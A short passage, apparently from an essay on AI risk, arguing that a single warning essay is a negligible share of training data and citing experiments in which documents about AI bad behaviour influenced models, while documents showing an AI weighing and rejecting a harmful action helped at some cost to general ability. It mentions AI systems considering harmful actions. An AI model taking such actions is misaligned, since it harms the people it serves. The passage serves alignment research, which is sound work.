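Still, this is a poor reason to withhold a warning. An essay of 10,000 words is about one part in 40 million of the text these models learned from, and matching the extra documents about bad behaviour would take about 400,000 such essays. A typical positive vision would not do much good either. The helpful documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas an essay about curing cancer contains no such example. Developers can add those examples themselves, even late in training, though in these experiments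 doing so lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.
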